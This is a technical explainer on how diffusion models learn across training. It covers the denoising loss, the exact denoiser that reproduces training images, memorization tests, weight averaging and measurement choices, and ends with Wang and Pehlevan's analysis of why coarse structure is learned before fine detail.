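# What Diffusion Models Learn at Each Stage of Training

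## How diffusion models are trained, and why the stage of training matters

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates images, sound, video or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models that turn a written description into a picture. Each relies on a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A mid-sized image model has several hundred million weights.

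The network's weights start out random, and its first outputs are useless. Training then adjusts the weights hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, using a few real examples each time. Eventually the model begins to produce plausible faces or landscapes. If the training set is small enough and training continues long enough, the model ends up reproducing the training examples. What the model has learned therefore depends on how far training has progressed. Researchers study this by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and comparing what each one can do.

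### Adding noise and removing it

Training requires only a collection of examples and a source of random numbers. We write x₀ for one example, such as the list of pixel values in a photograph. A single update goes as follows.

1. Pick an example x₀ and, at random, a noise level σ.
2. Draw z, a list of independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, one for each pixel value, and form the noisy example x = x₀ + σz.
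3. Run the network on x and σ. Its output, D(x, σ), is an estimate of the clean example, and a network in this role is a denoiser.
4. Measure the squared error between the estimate and x₀, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

In practice each update averages the error over a batch of examples, anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand. The quantity that training pushes down is the denoising loss. At one noise level it is

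L(σ) = E ‖D(x₀ + σz, σ) − x₀‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all pixel values and E averages over examples and noise draws. The full loss is a weighted average of L(σ) over noise levels. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, showed that several earlier kinds of diffusion model, which looked quite different on paper, fit this one template. Some models predict the noise z instead of the clean example, but since x₀ = x − σz, either prediction yields the other.

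A denoiser that minimizes this loss also supplies the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. Less formally, the score is the direction in which a small change to x would raise its probability fastest:

score(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

So one draws an arrow from the noisy image to the denoiser's estimate of the clean one, and rescales it. Generation follows these arrows. It starts from pure noise at a high noise level (80 in the settings of Karras and colleagues, who take the spread of the data itself to be 0.5) and lowers σ in steps. To go from σ to a smaller σ′, the simplest rule is

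x′ = (σ′/σ) · x + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(x, σ)

Each new image is a blend of the current noisy image and the denoiser's estimate, and at σ′ = 0 only the estimate remains. Karras and colleagues use a more accurate version of this rule and need 35 runs of the network to make one image with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Other samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step.

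A caption is one more input to the network. A text encoder turns the words into a list of numbers y, the network computes D(x, σ, y), and the loss stays the same. Using y lowers the error, so training shapes the weights to use it. When heavy noise hides everything in a picture, the word "horse" still narrows down what the picture could show. Class labels work the same way. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, convert the label and the noise level each into a list of 512 numbers and feed both lists to the network with the noisy image.

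### Training time and noise level

Training time τ and noise level σ are easy to confuse because both look like the passing of time. Training time counts weight updates, while the noise level falls from high to low as a model with fixed weights generates a single sample. Any checkpoint can run this whole process, though an early one will produce poor samples. In a grid with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each noise level, generating an image means moving along one row, and training means moving from row to row. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) tracks change across training by plotting the loss against τ at one low noise level.

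Diffusion models generate images from coarse to fine. At high σ, noise hides nearly everything, and the best available estimate is a blur. Karras and colleagues computed the ideal denoiser's output on CIFAR-10 and showed that it approaches the mean of the whole dataset as σ grows. Outlines and then textures appear only as σ decreases. This order does not establish that models also learn outlines before textures during training, though the phrase "coarse to fine" makes the two processes easy to confuse.

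We can't infer the order in which a model learns coarse and fine features from the order in which it generates them. Step 1 above draws a fresh noise level at every update, so the first thousand updates contain about as many low-noise tasks as the last thousand. The model also still generates from coarse to fine after training, when its weights are fixed.

Diffusion models may well learn in a particular order during training. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, distinguish the bias that arises during training from the bias that appears when a trained model samples. For simple linear denoisers, they derive that the model learns directions of high variance first. Evidence for such an order has to come from comparing different values of τ, and these comparisons do not always show one. Marion and Wu split the loss by noise level over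 a training run on CIFAR-10 to check whether denoising improves under heavy noise before it improves under light noise, and they observed no meaningful pattern.

### What a perfect denoiser would do

It is possible to work out exactly which denoiser minimizes the loss on a given training set, and the answer is awkward. Suppose the training set contains N examples x₁, …, x_N, and suppose the network is flexible enough to output anything at all for each input. Written out in full, the loss at noise level σ is an integral over all possible noisy inputs x:

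L(σ) = ∫ (1/N) Σᵢ p(x | xᵢ) ‖D(x, σ) − xᵢ‖² dx

Here p(x | xᵢ) is the probability density of getting x by adding noise to xᵢ, which for bell-curve noise is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). Since the output at one x places no constraint on the output at another, one can minimize separately at every x. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x, σ) to zero gives Σᵢ p(x | xᵢ)(D(x, σ) − xᵢ) = 0, and therefore

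D(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The best possible output is an average of the training examples, in which the ones closest to x count most. The formula doesn't depend on a network's weights, layers or training time, so anyone with the training set can evaluate it without training a network.

When σ is large, the exponentials are all close to 1 and the formula returns roughly the mean of the training set, which is the blur described above. When σ is small, a slight difference in distance makes a very large difference in weight, so the formula returns roughly the nearest example. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes each training example as pulling the noisy sample towards itself with a strength that depends on their distance.

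The smallest interesting case has two training examples, each a single number: +1 and −1. Both exponentials contain the factor exp(−(x² + 1)/2σ²), which cancels, and what remains is

D(x, σ) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, and a smaller σ makes it steeper. For the noisy input x = 0.3, the formula gives about 0.29 at σ = 1, which falls between the two examples. At σ = 0.3 it gives about 1.00, because with so little noise the input is very unlikely to have come from −1, which is more than four standard deviations away.

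Now let the denoiser generate. Start with a sample at 0.90 when σ = 3 and apply the blending rule from earlier, with σ falling to 1, 0.5, 0.3 and finally 0:

| Noise level σ | Sample x | Denoiser output D(x, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

The sample first shrinks towards the middle and hardly moves between σ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Over that interval the denoiser's output rises sharply from 0.35 to 0.89, and the sample then moves to +1. A sample that started at −0.90 would have ended at −1.

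Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, studied this two-point dataset and found that generation has two phases, with samples staying near the centre until the noise falls to a critical level. Random fluctuations near that level determine which of the two points a sample will reach, while much earlier fluctuations have little effect on the outcome. Ambrogioni (2023), in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models*, treats the case where noise is simply added, as it is here, and the critical level is σ = 1. The equation x = tanh(x/σ²) has only the solution x = 0 until σ falls below 1, when two more solutions appear and move towards the training points as σ decreases.

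The result for two points on a line extends to any set of distinct training examples. In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) follow the exact score down to zero noise without adding fresh noise on the way. They prove that the sample can only end up at a training example or on a boundary where two or more examples are equally near. In the two-point case, that boundary is the single value 0. They conjecture that a random start ends up on a boundary with probability zero, and their simulations are consistent with this.

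Adding captions still doesn't prevent the model from reproducing its training data. Minimizing the loss separately for each caption y gives the same kind of average, taken only over the examples with that caption. If only one example has it, the formula returns that example regardless of the noise. Baptista and colleagues also find that models with conditioning inputs return their training data.

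### Why useful models fall short of the optimum

A diffusion model that optimized its loss perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training images, but real models often don't. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) generated images from the exact formula on CIFAR-10 and got only copies. They then trained an ordinary network on the same 50,000 images and found no copies among 10,000 generated images at any point in the run. The network is more useful than the formula because it optimizes the loss less well. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* concludes that any creativity seen in diffusion models comes from a failure to optimize the objective perfectly.

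This is unusual in machine learning. An image classifier can fit every training example exactly and still do well on new ones, but Marion and Wu stress that a diffusion model cannot do both. They also point out that even the minimum loss is above zero, because the noise destroys information. At x = 0.3 and σ = 1, for example, no single output is right for both +1 and −1. A low loss is therefore an ambiguous sign, and it helps to have separate names for the two things one wants from a generative model.

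Marion and Wu define fidelity as how closely generated samples match the distribution the training examples came from, and novelty as the degree to which the samples are not copies of those examples. They reserve the word generalization for having both at once. A model that outputs pure static has perfect novelty and no fidelity, while a model that copies its training examples has high fidelity and no novelty. An untrained network is like the first model, the exact formula is like the second, and useful models fall somewhere in between.

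Architecture and training time both help keep a network from copying its training images. Bonnaire and colleagues describe training sets so large, relative to the number of weights, that the network cannot represent the exact formula. It settles on a smoother function and does not copy, however long training lasts. With fewer examples, the same network could represent the formula, but it learns it only late in training, and later still as the training set grows. If training ends before then, the model produces new images. Marion and Wu add the built-in biases of particular designs, such as networks that process an image in small local patches. How these influences interact is still unclear.

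Marion and Wu consider it mostly settled why large models do not copy their training data, and argue that researchers should turn to what a network learns before copying begins. Their own experiments stop at 16,384 training images, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may not hold at larger scales. Their proposal still makes sense, because if training is known to end in copying, which is undesirable, the interesting question about a model is how far its training has progressed.

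### Checkpoints and averaged weights

There is a practical complication in reading those facts off checkpoints, which is that the weights people test are usually not the weights that update τ produced. Each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. If the step size stays constant, which is still common practice for large diffusion models, the weights never come to rest but jitter around a good setting. The standard remedy is an exponential moving average (EMA), a second set of weights that trails behind the first:

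average(τ) = β · average(τ − 1) + (1 − β) · weights(τ)

Training continues from the raw weights, and the average is used only to generate samples. Averaging has a large effect. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 675 million weights and found that switching from the average to the raw weights worsened its FID by roughly 1.8 to 4.4 points. The averaged model scored about 9.2 late in the run. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far generated images are from real ones in the features of an image classifier, and lower is better.

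Hu et al. and Marion & Wu both set β to 0.9999. At that value, weights from about 7,000 updates ago still count half as much as the newest ones, so an averaged checkpoint reflects a stretch of training rather than a single step. An ability that appears abruptly in the raw weights tends to show up later and more gradually in the average. The distortion is worst near the start of training. If the average begins from the random initial weights, they still make up about 61 percent of it after 5,000 updates.

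*Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) avoids this with an averaging formula that gives the initial weights no share. It also stores two running averages every 4,096 updates and combines them later to approximate an average of any length. The best length differed between network designs and grew slowly as training went on, even when measured as a fraction of the run. Runs that kept no average can still be averaged afterwards from saved checkpoints. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) points out that merging checkpoints with exponentially decaying weights is the same operation as EMA. Two groups can thus take checkpoints at the same τ from the same run and test different models because they averaged differently.

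## How to measure what a checkpoint has learned

Researchers find out what a checkpoint has learned mainly by measuring either its error when removing noise from an image or the properties of the images it generates. Every measure misses something, and two measures of the same run can place the same change at quite different points in training.

### Loss at separate noise levels

The denoising loss needs almost no extra computation, since training already computes it, but it is hard to interpret as a single number. It averages over noise levels at which the task ranges from trivial to impossible, and different models weight those levels differently. Because x₀ = x − σz, an error in the estimated clean image is σ times the error in the estimated noise. A loss in noise units is therefore the clean-image loss divided by σ², so a clean-image error at σ = 0.1 counts 100 times as much as an equal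 error at σ = 1. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (Kim, 2026) proves that such a change of units only reweights the noise levels and leaves the best possible denoiser unchanged.

Models with nearly the same loss can still produce images of very different quality. On CIFAR-10, Kim trained nine versions of a U-Net, a common network design that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. The versions differed only in what the network predicted and in the units of the loss. Their errors on held-out images, all converted to clean-image units, ranged from 0.0536 to 0.0540, while their FIDs ranged from 1.12 to 25.49. Average loss can rank checkpoints from one run, but it is a poor guide to image quality.

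Splitting the loss by noise level gives more information. Deja, Trzciński and colleagues (2022), in *On Analyzing Generative and Denoising Capabilities of Diffusion-based Deep Generative Models*, tried an early version of this. They added noise to an image up to a chosen step, ran the model back to a clean image and measured the difference from the original, which began to grow after about 10 percent of the noising steps. More recent work fixes σ and computes L(σ) twice, once on training images and once on held-out (validation) images. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, express the difference as a fraction:

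G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

In their models, this gap widened with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. It was largest at intermediate noise levels, where validation error eventually started to rise while training error kept falling. Kaiser and Kollmann explain this pattern with a toy dataset of points on a circle. Under heavy noise, the denoiser returns roughly the mean of the data for any input, so training and validation errors are equally high. Under very light noise, the input is already close to the answer. At intermediate levels, the denoiser pulls its input towards particular training points, which reduces error only if the input came from one of them.

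"Held-out" can also mean two things here, because each denoising task combines an image with a noise draw. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, therefore distinguish three losses:

- the loss on the exact pairs of image and noise that the network trained on;
- the loss on training images with fresh noise;
- the loss on new images with fresh noise.

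A large enough network can reduce the first to zero if each image comes with a fixed set of noise draws. The second measures how close the network is to the exact formula that copies the training set. Only the third measures how close the network is to the distribution the images came from, and the third can get worse while the second improves.

### The gap to the lowest attainable loss

Since even a perfect denoiser has a loss above zero, a loss of 0.5 might be nearly perfect or very poor, depending on σ. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, work out the lowest value that any network could reach:

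L*(σ) = E‖x₀‖² − E‖D*(x, σ)‖²

Here D* is the exact formula, the weighted average of training examples. For the two-point dataset of +1 and −1, the first term is 1, and L* is about 0.90 at σ = 3, 0.45 at σ = 1 and 0.001 at σ = 0.3. A loss of 0.46 would therefore be almost perfect at σ = 1 but very poor at σ = 0.3.

Subtracting L* leaves a quantity with a simple meaning:

L(σ) − L*(σ) = E‖D(x, σ) − D*(x, σ)‖²

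The gap is the mean squared distance between the network's output and the exact formula's. It provides a scale with a true zero, so losses at different noise levels can be compared. As Xu and colleagues note, a gap of zero is not the goal, because the exact formula generates copies.

Estimating L* takes a lot of computation, because each noisy input requires an average over all N training images and the estimate needs two to three times N noisy inputs to settle. For CIFAR-10 that means at least 5 billion comparisons per noise level. For larger datasets, Xu and colleagues average over a random subset. At low noise, the average depends almost entirely on the image the noisy input came from, which a random subset would usually miss. They therefore always include that image, then reduce its weight because including it every time makes the task look easier than it is. On the two datasets small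 enough to check, the corrected estimate stayed very close to the full calculation.

Most of the models Xu and colleagues examined had their largest gaps at σ between roughly 0.14 and 7.4. A smaller gap went with a better FID below a critical noise level, where L* is practically zero, but with a worse FID around that level. When they shifted training effort towards noise levels below the critical one, the FID of one ImageNet model improved from 2.44 to 2.25. So which noise levels a checkpoint has fitted matters more than how small its total gap is.

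### Images from the same starting noise

The loss measures one denoising step at a time, but generating an image takes dozens or hundreds of steps. To see how the images change during training, researchers start every checkpoint from the same noise. If the sampler adds more noise along the way, that noise must match too. Any difference between the images then comes from the weights.

*Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses this method at 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 updates to compare a new training method with two baselines. At 50,000 updates, the elephant generated with the new method already has an eye, a tusk and a hanging trunk. But the figure shows 2 of 32 cases, which the researchers selected because the new method's early samples looked clear, so it doesn't establish how common the difference is.

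*There and Back Again* (2024) quantifies the comparison. The researchers trained one model on CIFAR-10 for 700,000 updates and another on 64-pixel ImageNet images for 1.5 million. At successive checkpoints, they generated 2,048 images from fixed noise and compared them with the finished model's images from the same noise. They used four similarity measures, ranging from pixel structure to neural network features. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. Training settled the content of each image early and mostly sharpened fine detail after that.

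Comparing each checkpoint with the final one measures how soon the output stops changing, not how soon it becomes correct. If a model draws hands with six fingers from early in training until the end, its early checkpoints will match the final one on finger count even though all of them are wrong.

A checkpoint can also be compared with a second model trained on different data. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 face photographs and generated images from identical noise. If two networks have learned only what faces have in common, their images should match. The average difference between the paired images shrank at first, until they were nearly identical, but began to grow again well before the test loss reached its minimum. So for a while, the networks got better at denoising new faces while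 their outputs drifted towards their own training sets. Neither the test loss nor a comparison with the final checkpoint would have revealed this drift.

### Distances between sets of images

Most papers judge a checkpoint by how closely its images, taken together, resemble real ones. To compute FID, one runs both sets through an image classifier called Inception and records 2,048 numbers (features) for each image. Each set then has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

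FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and generated images had 0.5 and 0.8, the FID would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

FID detects blur, missing kinds of image and wrong proportions between kinds. It compares only the means and covariances of the features, and it comes out too high when the image sets are small. Published values also depend on the protocol. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* compares 50,000 generated images with the entire training set and reports the lowest of three evaluations, so an FID computed from 2,000 images isn't comparable with its results.

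The sliced Wasserstein distance uses the whole distribution of features. One picks a random direction in feature space and gives every image a single number, its position along that direction. Then one sorts both lists of numbers, pairs smallest with smallest and so on, and averages the differences. For the lists 1, 2, 6 and 2, 3, 4, the pairs differ by 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is about 1.33. The final figure is an average over many directions. (Some versions square the differences first.)

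Neither distance shows which properties of the images are right, so researchers apply a probe to the samples to find out. For example, a classifier can identify the colour of each generated object, and researchers can then count how often it matches the caption. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) uses an existing classifier with 18 layers, whose early layers respond to small patterns and whose later layers respond to whole objects. The researchers generated 10,000 images per checkpoint and measured, at several depths of the classifier, how far the images' features were from those of real ImageNet photographs. They found that the model learned local features before the arrangement of the whole image. After 10,000 updates, it produced object-like parts that did not yet form coherent scenes.

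This result is compatible with *There and Back Again*, even though that paper found that content settled early and fine detail came last. That paper compares each image with the finished model's version, whereas this result comes from comparing whole sets of images with photographs. A brown blur in the right place can match the final picture of a dog fairly well long before a classifier would detect a dog in it. Probes can also mislead, because a classifier trained on real photographs can label malformed images with high confidence even when they are unlike anything in its training data.

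### Two tests for copying

A model that returned its training photographs would do very well on FID, so copying needs separate tests. One common test uses distances between pixel values. If a is the training image nearest to a generated image x, and b is the second nearest, then x counts as a copy when

‖x − a‖ / ‖x − b‖ < 1/3

The ratio is more useful than a fixed distance because a plain grey image is close to many training images without being a copy of any.

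In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the test to two models of the same design. Of 256 samples from the model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 92.2 percent were copies, while the model trained on all 50,000 images produced none. They then ran the test at individual noise levels by adding noise to a test image and denoising it once. The first model's copy rate peaked at about 26 percent for σ between 1.1 and 5.3 and fell to almost zero at very low noise.

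To find out which noise levels were responsible for the copies, they swapped the two denoisers during part of the generation process. When they used the 50,000-image denoiser between σ = 0.14 and σ = 8.4, the copying model produced no copies. The reverse swap raised the other model's copy rate from 0 to 92.2 percent. Swaps above or below that range had almost no effect. This is strong evidence for measuring the loss separately at each noise level, because an average over all levels would dilute the contribution of the range that determines whether the model copies.

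The other common test uses a network trained to recognize altered copies of an image. It can match images that differ in cropping or colour, which pixel distances handle badly. Marion and Wu use a network called SSCD, which converts each image into a vector of features. They count a sample as a copy if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of any training image exceeds 0.6, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

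The ratio test fails when the training set contains duplicates. If a photograph appears twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both versions, so the ratio is about 1 and the copy passes as new. Both tests also return only a yes or no, so they miss gradual movement towards the training set. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' face experiments, the ratio test flagged on average fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples at every checkpoint, while the comparison between networks showed a clear drift. Kaiser and Kollmann avoid a cut-off. They take the model's estimates of the clean image partway through generation, measure their average similarity to the 20 nearest training images and to the 20 nearest validation images, and take the difference. This difference grew with training time and model size, although similarity to the validation images did not fall.

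### One set of runs under several measures

Marion and Wu tracked several of these measures together. They trained U-Nets on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of CIFAR-10 and compared the output with the training images and 5,120 test images. They chose these sizes because a model trained on very few images never becomes good, while one trained on the usual large datasets does not start copying within a reasonable amount of training. They also varied the number of weights (3, 8, 26, 93 and 201 million), the batch size (16 to 128) and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update (10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴).

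Before running the experiment, they wrote down their predictions. They expected training and test loss to fall together up to some point, after which the test loss would diverge from the training loss and copies of training examples would start to appear. They expected FID and sliced Wasserstein distance to fall until that point and then rise.

The losses and the copying score behaved roughly as expected, but the distances did not. In a representative run with 2,048 images and 92 million weights, both distances fell, rose and then fell again, whether measured against the training images or the test images. In the middle of the run, the model had a low training loss but generated images that were, as a set, far from real ones.

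A pattern of a fall, a rise and a second fall is called double descent. In ordinary supervised learning, it appears in the error on new data, so training and test results should differ in this respect. Here they did not, and Marion and Wu suspect that the optimization process alone causes the pattern. They could not find the mechanism, and they saw no double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet. They point out the same pattern in an FID curve for face photographs, which Bonnaire and colleagues had published without commenting on the bump. Urfin and colleagues later found double descent in the test loss, but in a different experiment, where they increased the model's size and used a fixed set of noise draws per image. The bump in FID remains unexplained, and it may be a feature of small datasets.

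Why did the distances to the training and test images barely differ, even when the model was copying? The reason is the triangle inequality, which holds for any true distance d:

|d(generated, training) − d(generated, test)| ≤ d(training, test)

The training and test images come from the same source, so the right-hand side is small. If it is 1, and the generated images are at distance 10 from the training set, they must be between 9 and 11 from the test set. A model that copies perfectly would score 0 and 1. But a set of entirely new photographs would also score about 1 against the test set, so a good score there is no evidence of novelty. (FID is a squared distance, so the inequality applies to its square root.)

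To compare settings, Marion and Wu define the memorization time as the point where test loss diverges from training loss, and peak fidelity as the lowest sliced Wasserstein distance before that point. This memorization time tends to correlate with the time at which copying passes a threshold, but the two are not the same.

| Change | Number of updates before the losses part | Peak fidelity |
|---|---|---|
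| More training images | More, in proportion to N | Better |
| Larger network | Fewer | Better |
| Larger batches | Fewer, in inverse proportion to batch size | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | More than proportional scaling predicts | Better |

To test for proportionality, they plotted each run against a rescaled training time:

T = τ · (2,048/N) · (B/16) · (η/10⁻⁵)

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Up to the onset of copying, the curves for different N fell on top of each other, as did those for different B. The curves for different η did not, probably because large steps stop paying off in proportion as η approaches the value at which training breaks down.

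Enlarging the network improves peak fidelity but makes copying start earlier, which leaves less time to stop training. Removing data also makes copying start earlier, but it lowers peak fidelity, so the number of weights per training image can't be all that matters. Once copying had begun, the copying score rose more slowly with larger datasets, while batch size had almost no effect on how fast it rose.

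Peak fidelity relies on the cutoff at the memorization time to exclude copies, because sliced Wasserstein distance does not distinguish them from new images. In a run where the distance falls a second time, a cutoff placed slightly too late could inflate peak fidelity by including copies.

### How averaging, spacing and thresholds shift the date

When a model seems to acquire an ability, or to start copying, depends partly on measurement choices. Averaged weights are one source of error because they lag behind the raw weights, and the best amount of averaging differs between training methods. In *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024), the usual loss gave its best FID at β = 0.9999. With an added loss term that steadied training, the best value was about 0.99975, which cuts the lag by more than half. Comparing the two methods at a single β would therefore have favoured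 one of them.

More averaging can also make a model look further along in training. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) tests an image model with 422 million weights, whose saved checkpoints were already averages with β = 0.9999. Averaging those checkpoints with one another improved FID again, and FID reached low values sooner, although the training run was unchanged. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, changing the averaging length for a single block of weights, with everything else fixed, improved one model's FID from 7.24 to about 6.5.

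The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) shows samples beside their nearest training images after 256, 1,024, 10,000 and 125,000 epochs (passes through the training set). A network with 109 million weights has begun to copy training images by epoch 10,000. One with 63 million reaches a comparable stage only in the samples from epoch 125,000, so judging by these samples, its copying could have begun at any point between those two checkpoints. Networks can also be at different stages at the same epoch. Wide spacing can hide a change entirely, because FID seems to improve smoothly if no checkpoint falls within a bump like the one Marion and Wu found.

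When a change is gradual, its measured start depends on the threshold used to detect it. Suppose copying begins at update 100,000 and its rate then grows by 1 percentage point every 10,000 updates. With a threshold of 1 percent, the measured start is update 110,000, and with a threshold of 10 percent, it is update 200,000. Testing more samples can also reveal copying earlier in the same run. A model that copies 1 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of producing no copies among 256 samples, and practically no chance of producing none among 10,000.

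## Why coarse structure is usually learned before fine detail

Coarse patterns in photographs vary more from image to image than fine ones do, and in simple models of training, the patterns that vary most are learned first. Two neighbouring pixels show why coarse patterns vary more. Suppose each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Their sum divided by √2 measures the pair's overall brightness and has a variance of 1.9. Their difference divided by √2 measures the detail within the pair and has a variance of 0.1.

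Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, each spanning all the pixels, whose amounts are uncorrelated across the dataset. These patterns are called directions. One direction might be "bright above, dark below". The variance of a direction, λ, is how much the amount of that pattern varies from image to image. In natural images, these variances fall off steeply, as a power law. Wang and Pehlevan note that for faces, the directions with the largest variance capture coarse shape and those with the smallest capture fine texture.

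### One weight per direction

Wang and Pehlevan derive the order of learning for a linear denoiser, which multiplies the noisy image by a matrix and adds a constant. It has a separate matrix for each noise level. Its loss depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, and if the mean is zero, the problem splits into one small problem for each direction.

Let c be the amount of one pattern in a clean image, so that c has variance λ. The noisy image contains c + σz of it, and the denoiser multiplies this by a weight w. The error is (w − 1)c + wσz. Since the noise is independent of the image, the mean squared error is

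L(w) = (1 − w)²λ + w²σ²

The first term is the cost of shrinking the signal and the second is the cost of letting noise through. The slope of L is 2(λ + σ²)w − 2λ, which is zero at

w* = λ / (λ + σ²)

The best linear denoiser therefore keeps directions whose variance is well above σ² and nearly erases those whose variance is far below it. At σ² = 0.01, it multiplies a direction of variance 1 by about 0.99 and a direction of variance 0.01 by 0.5. At σ² = 1, it multiplies the same two directions by 0.5 and about 0.01.

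Training moves w down the slope. With a learning rate η and small steps, the weight changes at the rate

dw/dτ = −2η(σ² + λ)(w − w*)

and the solution is

w(τ) − w* = (w(0) − w*) · exp(−2ητ(σ² + λ))

The error in the weight shrinks exponentially, and it shrinks faster when the input varies more along that direction, whether the variation comes from the data or from the noise. It halves every ln 2 / (2η(σ² + λ)) updates. With 2η = 0.001 per update, the numbers are:

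| Variance of the direction, λ | Updates to halve the error at σ² = 0.01 | Updates to halve the error at σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 0.01 | 34,700 | 690 |

The finest of these directions takes 50 times as long to learn as the coarsest under light noise, but only twice as long under heavy noise, because heavy noise supplies most of the input's variance in every direction. An experimenter who looked only at heavy noise (σ² = 1) would therefore hardly notice that coarse directions are learned first.

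Noise hides this learning order only when the denoiser has a single layer. Wang and Pehlevan also solve a two-layer version in which the weight for each direction is w = p² and training adjusts p. A small p changes slowly because its effect on w is proportional to p. The weight follows an S-shaped curve, and the exponential in the solution, exp(−8ηλτ), doesn't depend on the noise level σ. The noise level still affects the final weight, but the denoiser learns high-variance directions first by the same margin at every noise level.

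### From weights to generated images

A weight belongs to one noise level, while a generated image depends on all of them. Along a single direction, one step of the sampling rule from σ to a smaller σ′ multiplies the sample's coordinate by

1 − (1 − w)(1 − σ′/σ)

Taking many small steps from a highest noise level σ_max to a lowest σ_min turns the initial variance σ_max² into

generated variance = σ_max² · exp(−2 ∫ (1 − w(σ))/σ dσ)

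A fully trained linear denoiser, which uses the best weight w* at every noise level, generates almost exactly the right variance, λ, in each direction. A denoiser that has learned nothing has w = 0 and generates a variance of σ_min², which is practically zero.

The time needed to learn the variance λ of a direction is roughly proportional to 1/λ and does not depend on σ². When σ² is far above λ, the best weight is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the integral. The learned variance therefore depends mainly on noise levels where σ² is about λ or less. At those levels, the learning rate factor σ² + λ is roughly between λ and 2λ, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn.

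Wang and Pehlevan's formula gives training times for the three directions in the table. If all weights start at zero and σ falls from 80 to 0.002 during sampling, the generated variance reaches half its target after about 2,700, 24,900 and 218,000 updates. Wang and Pehlevan instead define a direction's emergence as the moment its variance crosses the geometric mean of its initial and final values, which happens after about 620, 6,000 and 57,500 updates. For λ = 1, the generated variance is only 0.002 at that point, so their criterion marks when a direction starts to appear, not when it is finished. The ratios between the three times are nearly the same under both criteria.

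### Tests on real networks

The derivation assumes a linear denoiser, unlimited data at each update, tiny steps and separate weights for each noise level, none of which holds for a practical network. To see how much these assumptions matter, Wang and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks with ordinary settings, generated samples at successive checkpoints and measured the samples' variance along the directions of the training data. They fitted a power law in which the emergence time is proportional to 1/λ^α. The linear theory gives α close to 1, and α = 0 would mean all directions emerge together.

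Wang and Pehlevan fitted the law separately for directions that gain variance during training and those that lose it. Both kinds exist because their networks, following Karras and colleagues, add a fixed multiple of the noisy input to the network's own output. Kim gives the multiple as s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the overall spread of the data. This is the best weight for a direction of variance s², so an untrained network whose own output is near zero would generate about that variance in every direction. Training then has to raise the variance in coarse directions and lower it in fine ones. Wang and Pehlevan left out directions that started within a factor of two of their target, because their variance changed too little to show when they were learned.

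| Network and data | α, directions gaining variance | α, directions losing variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, artificial bell-curve data with 512 dimensions | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Fully connected, 32-pixel photographs of faces | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Convolutional U-Net, the same photographs | about 0 | about 0 |

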